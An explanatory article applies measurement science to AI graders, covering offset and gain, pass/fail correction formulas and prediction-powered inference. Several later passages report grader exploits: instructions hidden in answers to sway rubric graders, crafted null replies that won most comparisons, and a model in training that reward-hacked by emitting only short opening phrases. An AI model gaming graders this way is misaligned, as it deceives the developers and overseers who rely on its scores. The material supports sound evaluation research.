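# Checking automated graders of AI outputs against known values: constant and proportional errors

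## Automated graders and how instruments are calibrated

An automated grader is an AI model that scores the output of another AI model. For example, a developer testing a medical chatbot may have thousands of answers to mark and no budget for doctors to read them. The developer writes marking criteria, gives them to a large language model (LLM) with each answer, and records the score. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge or an autograder. A reward model does a similar but more specialised job. Developers train it, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to output a single number for any answer, and then use that number to train other models.

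Much of the appeal of automated graders is their low cost. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of graders for an AI dental hygiene coach, describes them as cheaper and faster than human marking. It also cites an earlier finding that strong models reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. Health researchers now also use graders to mark responses against criteria written by experts.

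Some graders return only a pass or a fail. Some return a number, often points on a rubric, which lists criteria and the points each one carries. Others read two answers and pick the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests graders on students' mathematics, uses the common terms "pointwise" for scoring one answer at a time and "pairwise" for choosing between answers. Developers use pairwise choices to collect preferences for training, and pointwise scores where they need an absolute judgment, as in reward models, rubric-based marking and feedback to students.

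A grader's results can depend on whether it scores answers or compares them in pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders often picked a winner between two answers even when the average scores they gave the two were close. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the grading of legal answers, reports that a GPT-5.4 grader came closer to attorneys' orderings when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored them against a rubric. Checking a model's scores therefore does not establish whether its pairwise choices are accurate, even on the same answers.

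These errors carry over into whatever people do with the results. If a grader adds five points to every score, a reader who compares a published score with a pass mark, or with a score from human markers, will overrate the system. Comparisons between two systems marked by the same grader are unaffected, because both received the extra five points. An equal bonus for every answer also has little effect on training, since the procedure still favours the same answers. Errors that differ between answers do more harm in training. For example, if the grader gives long answers higher scores than their quality deserves, a model trained on those scores will learn to write long answers.

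*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a small test in which an automated grader erred in two ways. Several language models took the written test of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and the human examining committee marked their work. The researchers then gave the same work to GPT-4o, along with the evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o's marks were all higher than the committee's, and they were also bunched together. It gave Claude 90 points and Bielik 85, although the researchers considered Bielik's work much worse. There were too few scripts to measure either fault precisely, but subtracting the same number of points from every mark would address only the first. Measurement science has long distinguished between two such faults in instruments.

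### Error, reference value and calibration

The standard dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement, is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Eight international bodies take part in the committee, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The 2012 text is the third edition with minor corrections. It assumes that measurement rests on the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering. That list does not include grading text, so we need to test whether each term fits graders as it comes up.

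JCGM defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. If a scale shows 55 kg for a 50 kg weight, the error is 5 kg. JCGM adds in a note that measurement error differs from a mistake. This distinction is useful with graders because the answer being graded may itself contain a mistake, such as a false statement. If the grader gives that answer the low score it deserves, there is no measurement error.

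Measurement error is the sum of a systematic part and a random part. JCGM defines the systematic part as the one that stays constant or varies predictably when somebody repeats the measurement. The random part varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that metrologists generally assume it averages to zero over many repetitions. If the size of the systematic part is known, a correction can compensate for it. A systematic error can be the same size everywhere on the scale or grow in proportion to the weight on the pan, since both are predictable.

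A reference value is the value used as the basis for comparison. According to JCGM, it may come from a certified material, a device such as a stabilised laser, a reference procedure or a comparison of standards, and it usually has its own uncertainty. For a grader, the equivalent of the certified material is a reference item, an output whose correct score someone has established without using the grader.

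JCGM's vocabulary distinguishes the reference value from the *true quantity value*, which is a value consistent with the definition of the quantity and which nobody can know in practice. People can know a conventional value, which is one they have agreed to use. There may be more than one true value, because definitions leave details open. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this with the diameter of a bored hole that is not perfectly round. A micrometer measures between two points, a coordinate measuring machine fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that will go in. The three results would differ even with better instruments, because each method measures a different thing that the word "diameter" permits. Marking schemes also leave details open. In a Thai bar-exam study that *SoK* describes,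 examiners disagreed about the same answer on a point that the grading regulation did not cover.

JCGM defines calibration as a two-step process. The metrologist first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values of measurement standards, with the uncertainties of both, and then uses that relation to turn later readings into measurement results. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), a member of the committee, publishes the definition with notes. According to the notes, a calibration may in some cases consist of an additive or multiplicative correction, and calibration should not be confused with adjustment.

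The warning applies to graders, because people often use "calibrating" to mean changing the instrument. JCGM calls that *adjustment of a measuring system*, the set of operations that makes an instrument give prescribed readings for given values. The instrument has to be calibrated before adjustment, and usually again afterwards. Running a grader on a hundred reference items and tabulating how its scores differ from the reference values is calibration, whereas rewriting its prompt to shrink those differences is adjustment, and the new prompt then needs a new table. Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" in a separate sense, for the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

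### Offset and gain

The simplest useful model of a grader, or of a scale, is a straight line with some scatter around it:

score = a + b × true value + random error

The number a is the offset: the average score of an item whose true value is zero. The number b is the gain: the average rise in the score when the true value rises by one unit. A perfect instrument has a = 0 and b = 1. Subtracting the true value from both sides gives the error:

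error = a + (b − 1) × true value + random error

The first term is the error of fixed size. The second is the proportional error, which vanishes only when b equals 1.

If a scale reads 2 kg when empty and 108 kg under a 100 kg weight, the empty reading gives the offset, a = 2. The reading rose by 106 kg for a true rise of 100 kg, so b = 106/100 = 1.06. Subtracting 2 from any later reading and dividing the result by 1.06 gives a better estimate of the weight. A reading of 23.2 kg, for instance, becomes 20 kg.

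Pressing the zero button would subtract 2 kg from every reading, which would remove the offset but leave the gain unchanged. The scale would then read 0 kg when empty and 106 kg under the 100 kg weight. JCGM calls this *zero adjustment of a measuring system*, an adjustment that makes a zero value give a null reading.

The offset, a, is close to what metrologists call zero error, but JCGM defines zero error as the error when the *measured* value is zero, while a is the reading when the *true* value is zero. The scale in the example would read zero only if something pulled its pan upwards with a force equal to the weight of about 1.89 kg (2 divided by 1.06), so its zero error is about 1.89 kg and its offset is 2 kg. The two are equal when the gain is 1.

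Now suppose the owner of the scale had only one weight, of 50 kg, and saw a reading of 55. The error at that weight is 5 kg, but the owner can't tell from this reading what the error is at other weights, because many scales with different errors at other weights would also read 55 at 50 kg.

| Scale | Offset a | Gain b | Reading at 0 kg | Reading at 50 kg | Reading at 100 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
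| Offset only | 5 | 1 | 5 | 55 | 105 |
| Gain only | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 55 | 110 |
| The scale above | 2 | 1.06 | 2 | 55 | 108 |

Any offset a and gain b with a + 50b = 55 would explain the reading equally well. The choice matters as soon as the owner weighs something else. If a 20 kg object reads 23.2 kg, an owner who assumes an offset of 5 kg will report 18.2 kg, and one who assumes a gain of 1.1 will report about 21.1 kg. Separating offset from gain takes at least two reference weights, preferably far apart, with a zero reference at the bottom of the range and a span reference near the top.

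Comparing averages has the same weakness as using the single weight. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports that a GPT-5.4-mini grader's average score was within 0.01 raw points of the average from human reviewers marking blind, but the typical gap on individual solutions was 10.8 raw points. In the linear model, the average error is a + (b − 1) × the average true value (if the random part averages out), which can be zero even for a poor instrument. Suppose answers average 50 on a scale of 100 and a grader has an offset of 20 and a gain of 0.6. Its average error is 20 − 0.4 × 50 = 0, yet it gives 74 points to an answer worth 90 and 26 to an answer worth 10. The two BenGER figures do not show whether that grader behaves this way, because random scatter in the grader's or the reviewers' scores could also produce them.

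Averaging repeated weighings does not remove the constant or proportional error either. If the owner weighs the 50 kg weight a hundred times and takes the average, the random part of the error shrinks to about a tenth of its size in a single weighing, provided that the weighings are independent. But the average converges on 55 kg, because every reading includes both a and b × 50.

Running a grader several times on the same answers tests its repeatability, much as weighing an object again tests a scale's. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two OpenAI models this way on 29 tasks, with 50 pairwise and 50 pointwise trials per question. On average, a majority vote over 11 trials was enough to match the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability. Because the 50-trial verdict is also the grader's own, this match shows which answer the grader tends to choose, but not whether that answer is better. A grader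 can be very consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

A straight line passes through any two points, so the owner cannot tell from the weights at 0 and 100 kg whether the scale follows a line in between. Checking that takes a third weight in the middle. The references may also be wrong. If the "100 kg" weight actually weighed 106 kg, the scale's true gain would be 1, and the owner would have blamed the scale for an error in the weight. An auditor who checks a grader against human marks runs the same risk.

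### What the straight line assumes

The model assumes that the scale has equal intervals, so that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Kilograms have this property, but it is much less clear that marks out of five do. JCGM defines an *ordinal quantity* as one that people can put in order but cannot meaningfully add or subtract, and its examples include Rockwell hardness and a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. If essay quality is ordinal, an essay marked 4 is better than one marked 2 but not "twice as good", and a gain of 0.8 depends partly on how someone numbered the grades. Points on a rubric have a stronger claim to equal intervals, but only because an examiner decided what each criterion is worth.

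Pass/fail verdicts need separate treatment because they are categories. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) Gold Book defines a counterpart for them, *systematic examination error*, as the fraction of results whose error stays constant or varies predictably on repetition. For a pass/fail grader, the natural quantities to measure are the share of correct outputs it passes (sensitivity) and the share of incorrect outputs it fails (specificity). In pairwise choices, an offset common to both answers cancels, and any positive gain leaves the better answer ahead, random error aside. A grader's scores could therefore be far too generous and far too compressed while its choices between answers remained sound.

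The line also has to be straight. A grader that cannot score above 10 cannot add points to answers that already deserve 10, so if it is generous lower down, its line must bend near the top. Metrologists have a similar problem with any instrument that measures over a continuous range, because they cannot test every value. Phillips and colleagues say that engineering judgement has to cover the untested values.

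The most doubtful assumption is that the systematic error depends only on the true value. A decent scale gives the same reading for 50 kg of iron and 50 kg of flour, but graders often give different scores to answers of equal merit. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier work in which pairwise graders reacted to the order of the answers, rewarded length and favoured text that they had generated themselves. Order can't affect a grader that sees one answer at a time, but other irrelevant features still can, even when the grader uses a rubric. *SoK* reports that when attackers hid instructions to the grader inside an answer, the attack worked on graders using a rubric 56.9% of the time on average. If answers of equal merit get different scores, no single pair of numbers a and b describes the grader.

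Metrologists handle such dependence by stating the conditions under which a calibration holds. Phillips and colleagues point out that calibrating a micrometer on flat, parallel blocks does not calibrate it for measuring balls, because the shape of its jaws affects the measurement of a ball in a way that calibration on the blocks does not test. *BenGER* reports a possible parallel in grading whether legal solutions reached the right result. The correlation between grader and human scores was 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for solutions written by language models. Differences like this one raise the usual question about reference items, which is whether the grader treats them as it treats ordinary outputs (their commutability).

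These checks require a known value to compare against. The owner of a scale can check it with a weight because other people have already established the weight's mass through an unbroken chain of comparisons back to the kilogram. Some AI outputs have a reference that is nearly as reliable. The answer to a multiplication is right or wrong regardless of how it is graded, and a researcher can plant an error in a correct proof and know that it is there. For an essay, the best available reference may be the average mark from a few people who disagree with one another. For some of the qualities that graders now score, nobody has agreed on what the right score would be. Which of a grader's errors can be checked against known values?

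## The arithmetic of pass/fail graders

Pass/fail graders are the only kind that the straight-line model fits exactly. An answer's true value is either 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), so the scale has no middle where the line could bend. Developers mostly use these graders to estimate a system's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, but the figure they report is the share that the grader passed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate either share from the other.

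Call the true accuracy θ (theta). An answer can pass in two ways. It may be correct, which has probability θ, and then the grader passes it with a probability equal to its sensitivity. Or it may be wrong, which has probability 1 − θ, and then the grader passes it by mistake with probability 1 − specificity, the false-pass rate. The law of total probability says to add the two:

expected pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

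Gathering the terms that contain θ gives:

expected pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

This equation has the same form as the bathroom scale's, a + b × true value. The offset a is the false-pass rate and the gain b is Youden's J. The equation is exact for any set of answers, as long as the sensitivity and specificity are the grader's values on that set.

Reference items fix the two ends of the line. The offset, a, is the pass rate on answers known to be wrong (the zero reference), and the sensitivity, a + b, is the pass rate on answers known to be correct (the span reference).

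A pass/fail grader's errors are more limited than a scale's. Its offset can't be negative, and since J is at most 1, it can shrink true differences but can't enlarge them. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a grader that passes everything. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, and it gives every system an accuracy of 100%.

### A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7

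In Lee and colleagues' main example, the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its expected pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the fraction of answers that are correct.

| True accuracy | Expected pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 22 points too high |
| 75% | 75% | none |
| 95% | 87% | 8 points too low |

The grader overstates the accuracy of weak systems because they produce many wrong answers that it can pass by mistake. It understates the accuracy of strong systems because nearly all its mistakes there are correct answers marked as failures. The measured pass rate equals the true accuracy when that accuracy is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

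At that crossing point the offset and the gain cancel, as they can in any comparison of averages. If 750 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader fails 75 of those and passes 75 of the 250 wrong ones, so it passes 750 in all. The reported accuracy matches the true accuracy, although 150 verdicts are wrong. An auditor would see the problem only by counting wrongly failed and wrongly passed answers separately.

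### What happens to comparisons

If two systems have true accuracies of 70% and 80%, the grader reports 72% and 78%, so a gap of 10 points appears as 6. The offset cancels, as it does on any scale, but the gain multiplies the gap by 0.6. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of graders that compare successive versions of coding agents, states the general rule that if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the reported gap has the right sign and is J times its true size.

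An offset and gain shared by both systems can hide a difference but can't create one, because a true difference of 0 multiplied by J is still 0. The grader can report a false difference only if its error rates differ between the systems. Suppose two systems are both right half the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 on each but passes 30% of one system's wrong answers and 40% of the other's. It will report pass rates of 60% and 65%.

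The overall J can also be the wrong multiplier. Li shows that when J varies from task to task, the value that counts is the one on tasks that only one version solves, because the other tasks add nothing to the gap. Those tasks may well be harder to grade. If J is 0.8 on most tasks but 0.4 on the ones where the versions differ, the measured gap shrinks to 40% of its true size. The measured gap can reverse even if the grader treats both versions alike on every task. For example, if a new version gains ten tasks on which J is 0.3 and loses six on which J is 0.7, it solves four more tasks overall, but the expected change in passes is 10 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.7, a loss of 1.2.

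### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the line can read it backwards. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for doctors who want to know how common a disease is but have only an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to graders:

corrected accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

This subtracts the offset and divides by the gain, as the owner of the scale did. A pass rate of 42% becomes (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6, or 20%.

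In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. They come from a calibration set, a batch of answers that people have marked and the grader has marked too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy, which measures how much it would scatter if someone repeated the whole exercise:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

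Here p is the pass rate, n the number of answers that only the grader marked, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. The first term is easy to shrink by running the grader on more answers. The other two shrink only if people mark more answers. Dividing by J² inflates all three terms, multiplying the variance by 2.8 at J = 0.6 and by 25 at J = 0.2.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues recommend a version taken from earlier work on disease testing. It also shifts the centre slightly and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which steadies the interval in small samples. They simulated it with the 0.9/0.7 grader, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, repeating each setting 10,000 times. Intervals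 around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of θ. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time throughout.

Lee and colleagues say that with this grader and a raw pass rate of 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide needs about 200 human-labelled calibration examples. At the 95% level, however, their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 100 examples of each kind, and getting below 10 takes about 180 of each kind. Even this is a favourable case. The grader would pass 30% of answers if all of them were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and the half of the interval that would fall below zero is cut off. Accuracies in the middle of the range need more examples. For a system that is right half the time, 200 examples give an interval from about 41% to 59%, and narrowing that to 45–55% takes roughly 640.

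The split between correct and wrong examples matters too. If a system is mostly wrong, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate, so the labels should go mainly to wrong answers. Lee and colleagues derive this approximate rule:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

For the 0.9/0.7 grader and a pass rate of 42%, the ratio is about 2.4, so a budget of 200 labels should cover 141 wrong answers and 59 correct ones. This cuts the margin of error from about ±12 points to about ±10. For a pass rate of 87%, the rule gives 41 wrong answers and 159 correct ones. Applying the rule requires the error rates that the labels are supposed to measure, so the procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten answers of each kind. The rule also assumes a nearly perfect grader. Minimising the variance directly in the first case would raise the number of wrong answers to about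 172, but the extra gain is small.

Choosing the split this way requires answers that someone already knows to be right or wrong, or can deliberately make right or wrong. A random sample of a system's output contains whatever mix of right and wrong answers the system produces.

The same idea works for marks with more than two levels. Instead of two error rates, the auditor estimates a table showing how often answers that deserve a given mark receive each possible mark, then inverts the table to correct the counts. This treats marks as categories, so it doesn't assume they are equally spaced, an assumption that makes a gain hard to interpret on a five-point scale. In a small simulation by Lee and colleagues, a grader that favoured the middle of a six-level scale, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", marked 1,000 invented papers. It put about 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged,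 and the correction reduced that to about 265. The corrected counts varied more from run to run than the uncorrected ones. Each extra level also adds error rates to estimate.

### Are the human labels better spent directly?

If people have to mark 200 answers anyway, the developer could estimate the system's accuracy from those marks alone. For a system that is right half the time, 200 marks on randomly chosen answers give a margin of error of about 7 points. The corrected grader, calibrated on 200 marks, gives a wider margin of about 9 points for the same system, however many answers it grades.

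Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the grader to help, and even then it helps only for systems of moderate accuracy. At 0.9, it helps when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. They checked seven graders against these conditions using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None met the conditions, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

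This comparison assumes a fresh calibration for each system. If the grader's error rates stay the same across systems, one set of labels could serve many systems, which would change the comparison, but researchers disagree about how often that happens. The comparison also assumes that Rogan–Gladen is the best way to combine a grader's verdicts with human labels, which isn't true for a single system.

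### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in the journal *Science* in 2023. It starts from a random sample of the very answers that the developer wants to evaluate. People mark the sample, and the estimate is:

PPI estimate = grader's pass rate on all the answers − (grader's pass rate on the sample − human pass rate on the sample)

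Suppose the grader passes 42% of 10,000 answers. People mark a random sample of 200 and accept 40, while the grader passed 84 of the same 200. The grader's pass rate on the sample was too high by 44 answers in 200, or 22 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate for all 10,000 answers is 42 − 22 = 20%.

PPI measures the combined effect of the offset and the gain at the accuracy of the system under test, then subtracts it. Because it doesn't separate the two, the correction applies only at that accuracy. There, it works for any pattern of error, including errors that depend on an answer's length or style, because the random sample contains the same lengths and styles as the rest of the answers.

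This limit matters when the labels come from a different set of outputs. If a system's true accuracy is 95% and the grader reports 87%, subtracting 22 points gives 65%, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives 95%. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the test accuracy at 50% and varying the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. The PPI estimate drifted from the true value, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate did not, because the simulated grader had the same error rates on both sets.

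A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ (lambda), for how much to trust the grader:

PPI++ estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the unmarked answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The method picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that λ falls towards zero as J does, so with a useless grader the estimate relies only on the human labels. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its estimate becomes very unstable as J approaches zero.

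The difference is easy to see with the 0.9/0.7 grader. Suppose it marks 10,000 answers from a system that is right half the time, and people mark 200 of them. The standard formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Typical estimate | Margin either side |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 1.0 point |
| Human labels alone | 50% | 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 9.1 points |
| PPI | 50% | 6.1 points |
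| PPI++ | 50% | 5.5 points |

The raw pass rate has by far the narrowest interval, and it is 10 points off.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering of the corrected methods holds in general. In large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and for pass/fail verdicts no well-behaved method can beat PPI++ with the best λ. The proof assumes that the human-marked answers are drawn at random from the same pool as the rest. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

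They then tried real votes from Chatbot Arena, on three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as graders, and a random tenth of the votes served as the labelled sample. The estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide and PPI++ intervals 0.27 to 0.30. But the labelled sample in each dataset was only 40 to 50 votes, and those votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide for a win rate near one half. With graders this weak, even PPI++ seems to have been no more precise than the human votes alone.

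### How much a grader adds to the human labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers rules for telling in advance whether a grader will help. The paper comes with evalstats, an open-source Python package that applies PPI++ to means and to nine common statistical tests. The useful quantity is ρ² (rho squared), the square of the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. With L human labels among N graded answers:

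effective number of labels = L / [1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N)]

If ρ² is 0.4, then 50 human labels among 1,000 answers give an estimate about as precise as 81 labels would without the grader. In Arawjo's simulations, the gains became worth having at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the grader multiplied the effective number of labels by roughly 1.5. At 0.6, it multiplied that number by about 2.3. Below 0.2, the advice is to improve the grader or drop it. The package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system. People must choose at random which answers to label, and must not reuse answers they looked at while tuning the grader's prompt, since the grader will look better on those than it is.

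For a pass/fail grader, ρ² equals J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)], so it depends on the system as well as the grader. The 0.9/0.7 grader has a ρ² of 0.375 when the true accuracy is 50%, just short of Arawjo's target. At 95% accuracy its ρ² is only 0.15, although its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A grader that was useful for last year's system may therefore be of little use for a much better one.

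Comparisons usually gain less than single accuracies. Li shows why for two versions tested on the same tasks. The versions mostly succeed and fail together, so little of the variation that the grader picks up is about the difference between them. If the versions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.6 and the grader's mistakes on them are unrelated, a grader that makes labels count 1.6 times for a single accuracy makes them count only 1.24 times for the difference. Mistakes that repeat across both versions restore some of the benefit, because they cancel. On Li's coding agents, adding the grader to 80 human-labelled tasks narrowed the interval for the difference by just 5%. (The "human" labels there were test results from running the code.)

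The correction is needed even when a grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good and the grader had some built-in bias, such as favouring long answers, and counted how often a standard test on the raw scores found a significant difference. This should happen 5% of the time. With pass/fail verdicts, closer agreement reduced these false alarms, but the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement beyond chance that many researchers call "almost perfect". With points on a five-point scale, false alarms were most common at agreement levels of 0.8 to 0.9, probably because high agreement leaves little random scatter, so even a small bias in favour of one system can produce a significant result.

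The bias can also hide a real effect. One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses synthetic scores for 60 pieces of written feedback, each produced with and without a set of plain-writing rules. The rules' true effect was to improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shortened it. The simulated grader had passed an ordinary agreement check with a score of 0.83, yet it gave longer feedback higher scores. On the raw scores, the plain version scored 0.08 points lower. PPI++ with 15 human labels per version put the plain version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

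### When correction does more harm than good

Every correction replaces a systematic error with a random one, which is sometimes larger. The 0.9/0.7 grader reports 72% for a system with a true accuracy of 70%. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on 100 correct and 100 wrong examples removes those 2 points of error but adds random error with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by the veterinary epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that the corrected figure can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. But the developer can't tell when to prefer the raw figure without already knowing that the true accuracy is near the crossing point.

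Low J or a small calibration set makes the swap worse, because noise in the estimated error rates carries over into the result. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the system's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, but let the error rates vary only within a range that the labelled answers make plausible. This reduces scatter, at the risk of biasing the result if the range is wrong. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also split the answers by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

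The correction fails at the ends of the scale, and no correction can recover defects when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined graders that look for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Putting a flag rate of zero into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero defects if the specificity is perfect and a negative number if it isn't.

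When the true rate is low, the expected raw rate still cannot fall below the grader's false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The grader correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of about 0.84. Even with a grader this good, any raw rate below 3.2% would correct to less than zero, and the researchers set such results to zero. They also included the uncertainty in both error rates in their intervals by drawing new values for the rates in each of 10,000 resamplings of the data. This is sensible because three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

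The most serious harm comes from correcting with the wrong error rates. If a developer uses one calibration for two systems, correcting each pass rate and subtracting gives the raw gap divided by J. When J is positive, the correction can widen the gap but never reverse it. In the earlier example of two equally good systems with false-pass rates of 30% and 40%, correcting both with the first system's error rates increases the gap from 5 points to 8.3. On Li's coding agents, reusing the previous version's calibration raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5.

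Fiedler found a case in which the grader's verdicts clearly favored the less accurate model. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Calibrating separately on each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, which also used labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval just missed the true value of 4.8.

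The interval from 19 to 49 points behind covers sampling error in the answers and in the calibration set, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the grader's error rates apply to a different model's answers. More labels of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong value.

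## Experiments with outputs of known correctness

A grader can agree closely with human markers and still be useless if the test contains few wrong answers. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a grader on 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The grader had to mark, among other things, whether each response's description was faithful. It passed every response, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 of the 105 (97%) but missed all three inaccurate descriptions. Its specificity in this test was zero, although three wrong answers are too few to say much about its specificity in general.

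An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing which answers to grade instead of taking whatever mix a system produces. Known wrong answers are the zero references, and known correct answers are the span references.

### Answers with no content

The easiest zero reference to produce is an answer with no useful content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", which give the same uninformative reply to every instruction, in three popular benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the grader. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 model, replies that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. A reply built to confuse the grader won 86.5% of the time after the benchmark's adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. That reply also averaged 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

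Only the self-praising replies are an ordinary zero check. The 86.5% measures how well the grader resists an attack, which matters for a public leaderboard, but it is not the grader's false-pass rate on bad answers that weren't written to fool it.

A year later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found high false-pass rates with simple attacks. They answered questions from five datasets with ten content-free responses, such as a blank space or a single generic word, and gave each grader the correct answer for comparison. The table also gives the graders' accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-checked set of ordinary right and wrong answers.

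| Grader | Content-free answers passed, average | Worst combination of answer and dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM 7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The last column hardly varies, while the second ranges from almost zero to about 80%. A grader that passed two-thirds of ordinary wrong answers could not score 94% on a benchmark that contained many of them, so Qwen2.5 72B must grade empty answers differently from ordinary ones. In metrological terms, the blank is not commutable, so the 66.8% pass rate on empty answers is a poor estimate of the grader's offset on real outputs.

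But answers that are rare in ordinary use can become common once a model trains against the grader. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a model they were training stopped answering questions and produced only short opening phrases, because the grader, Qwen2.5 72B, kept rewarding them.

The rates also depended on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 0.7% of the content-free answers on a general-knowledge dataset and 28.2% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. o1 passed 17.6% on primary-school arithmetic but only 0.4% on the harder AIME problems. A zero check on one kind of question therefore gives the offset for that kind only.

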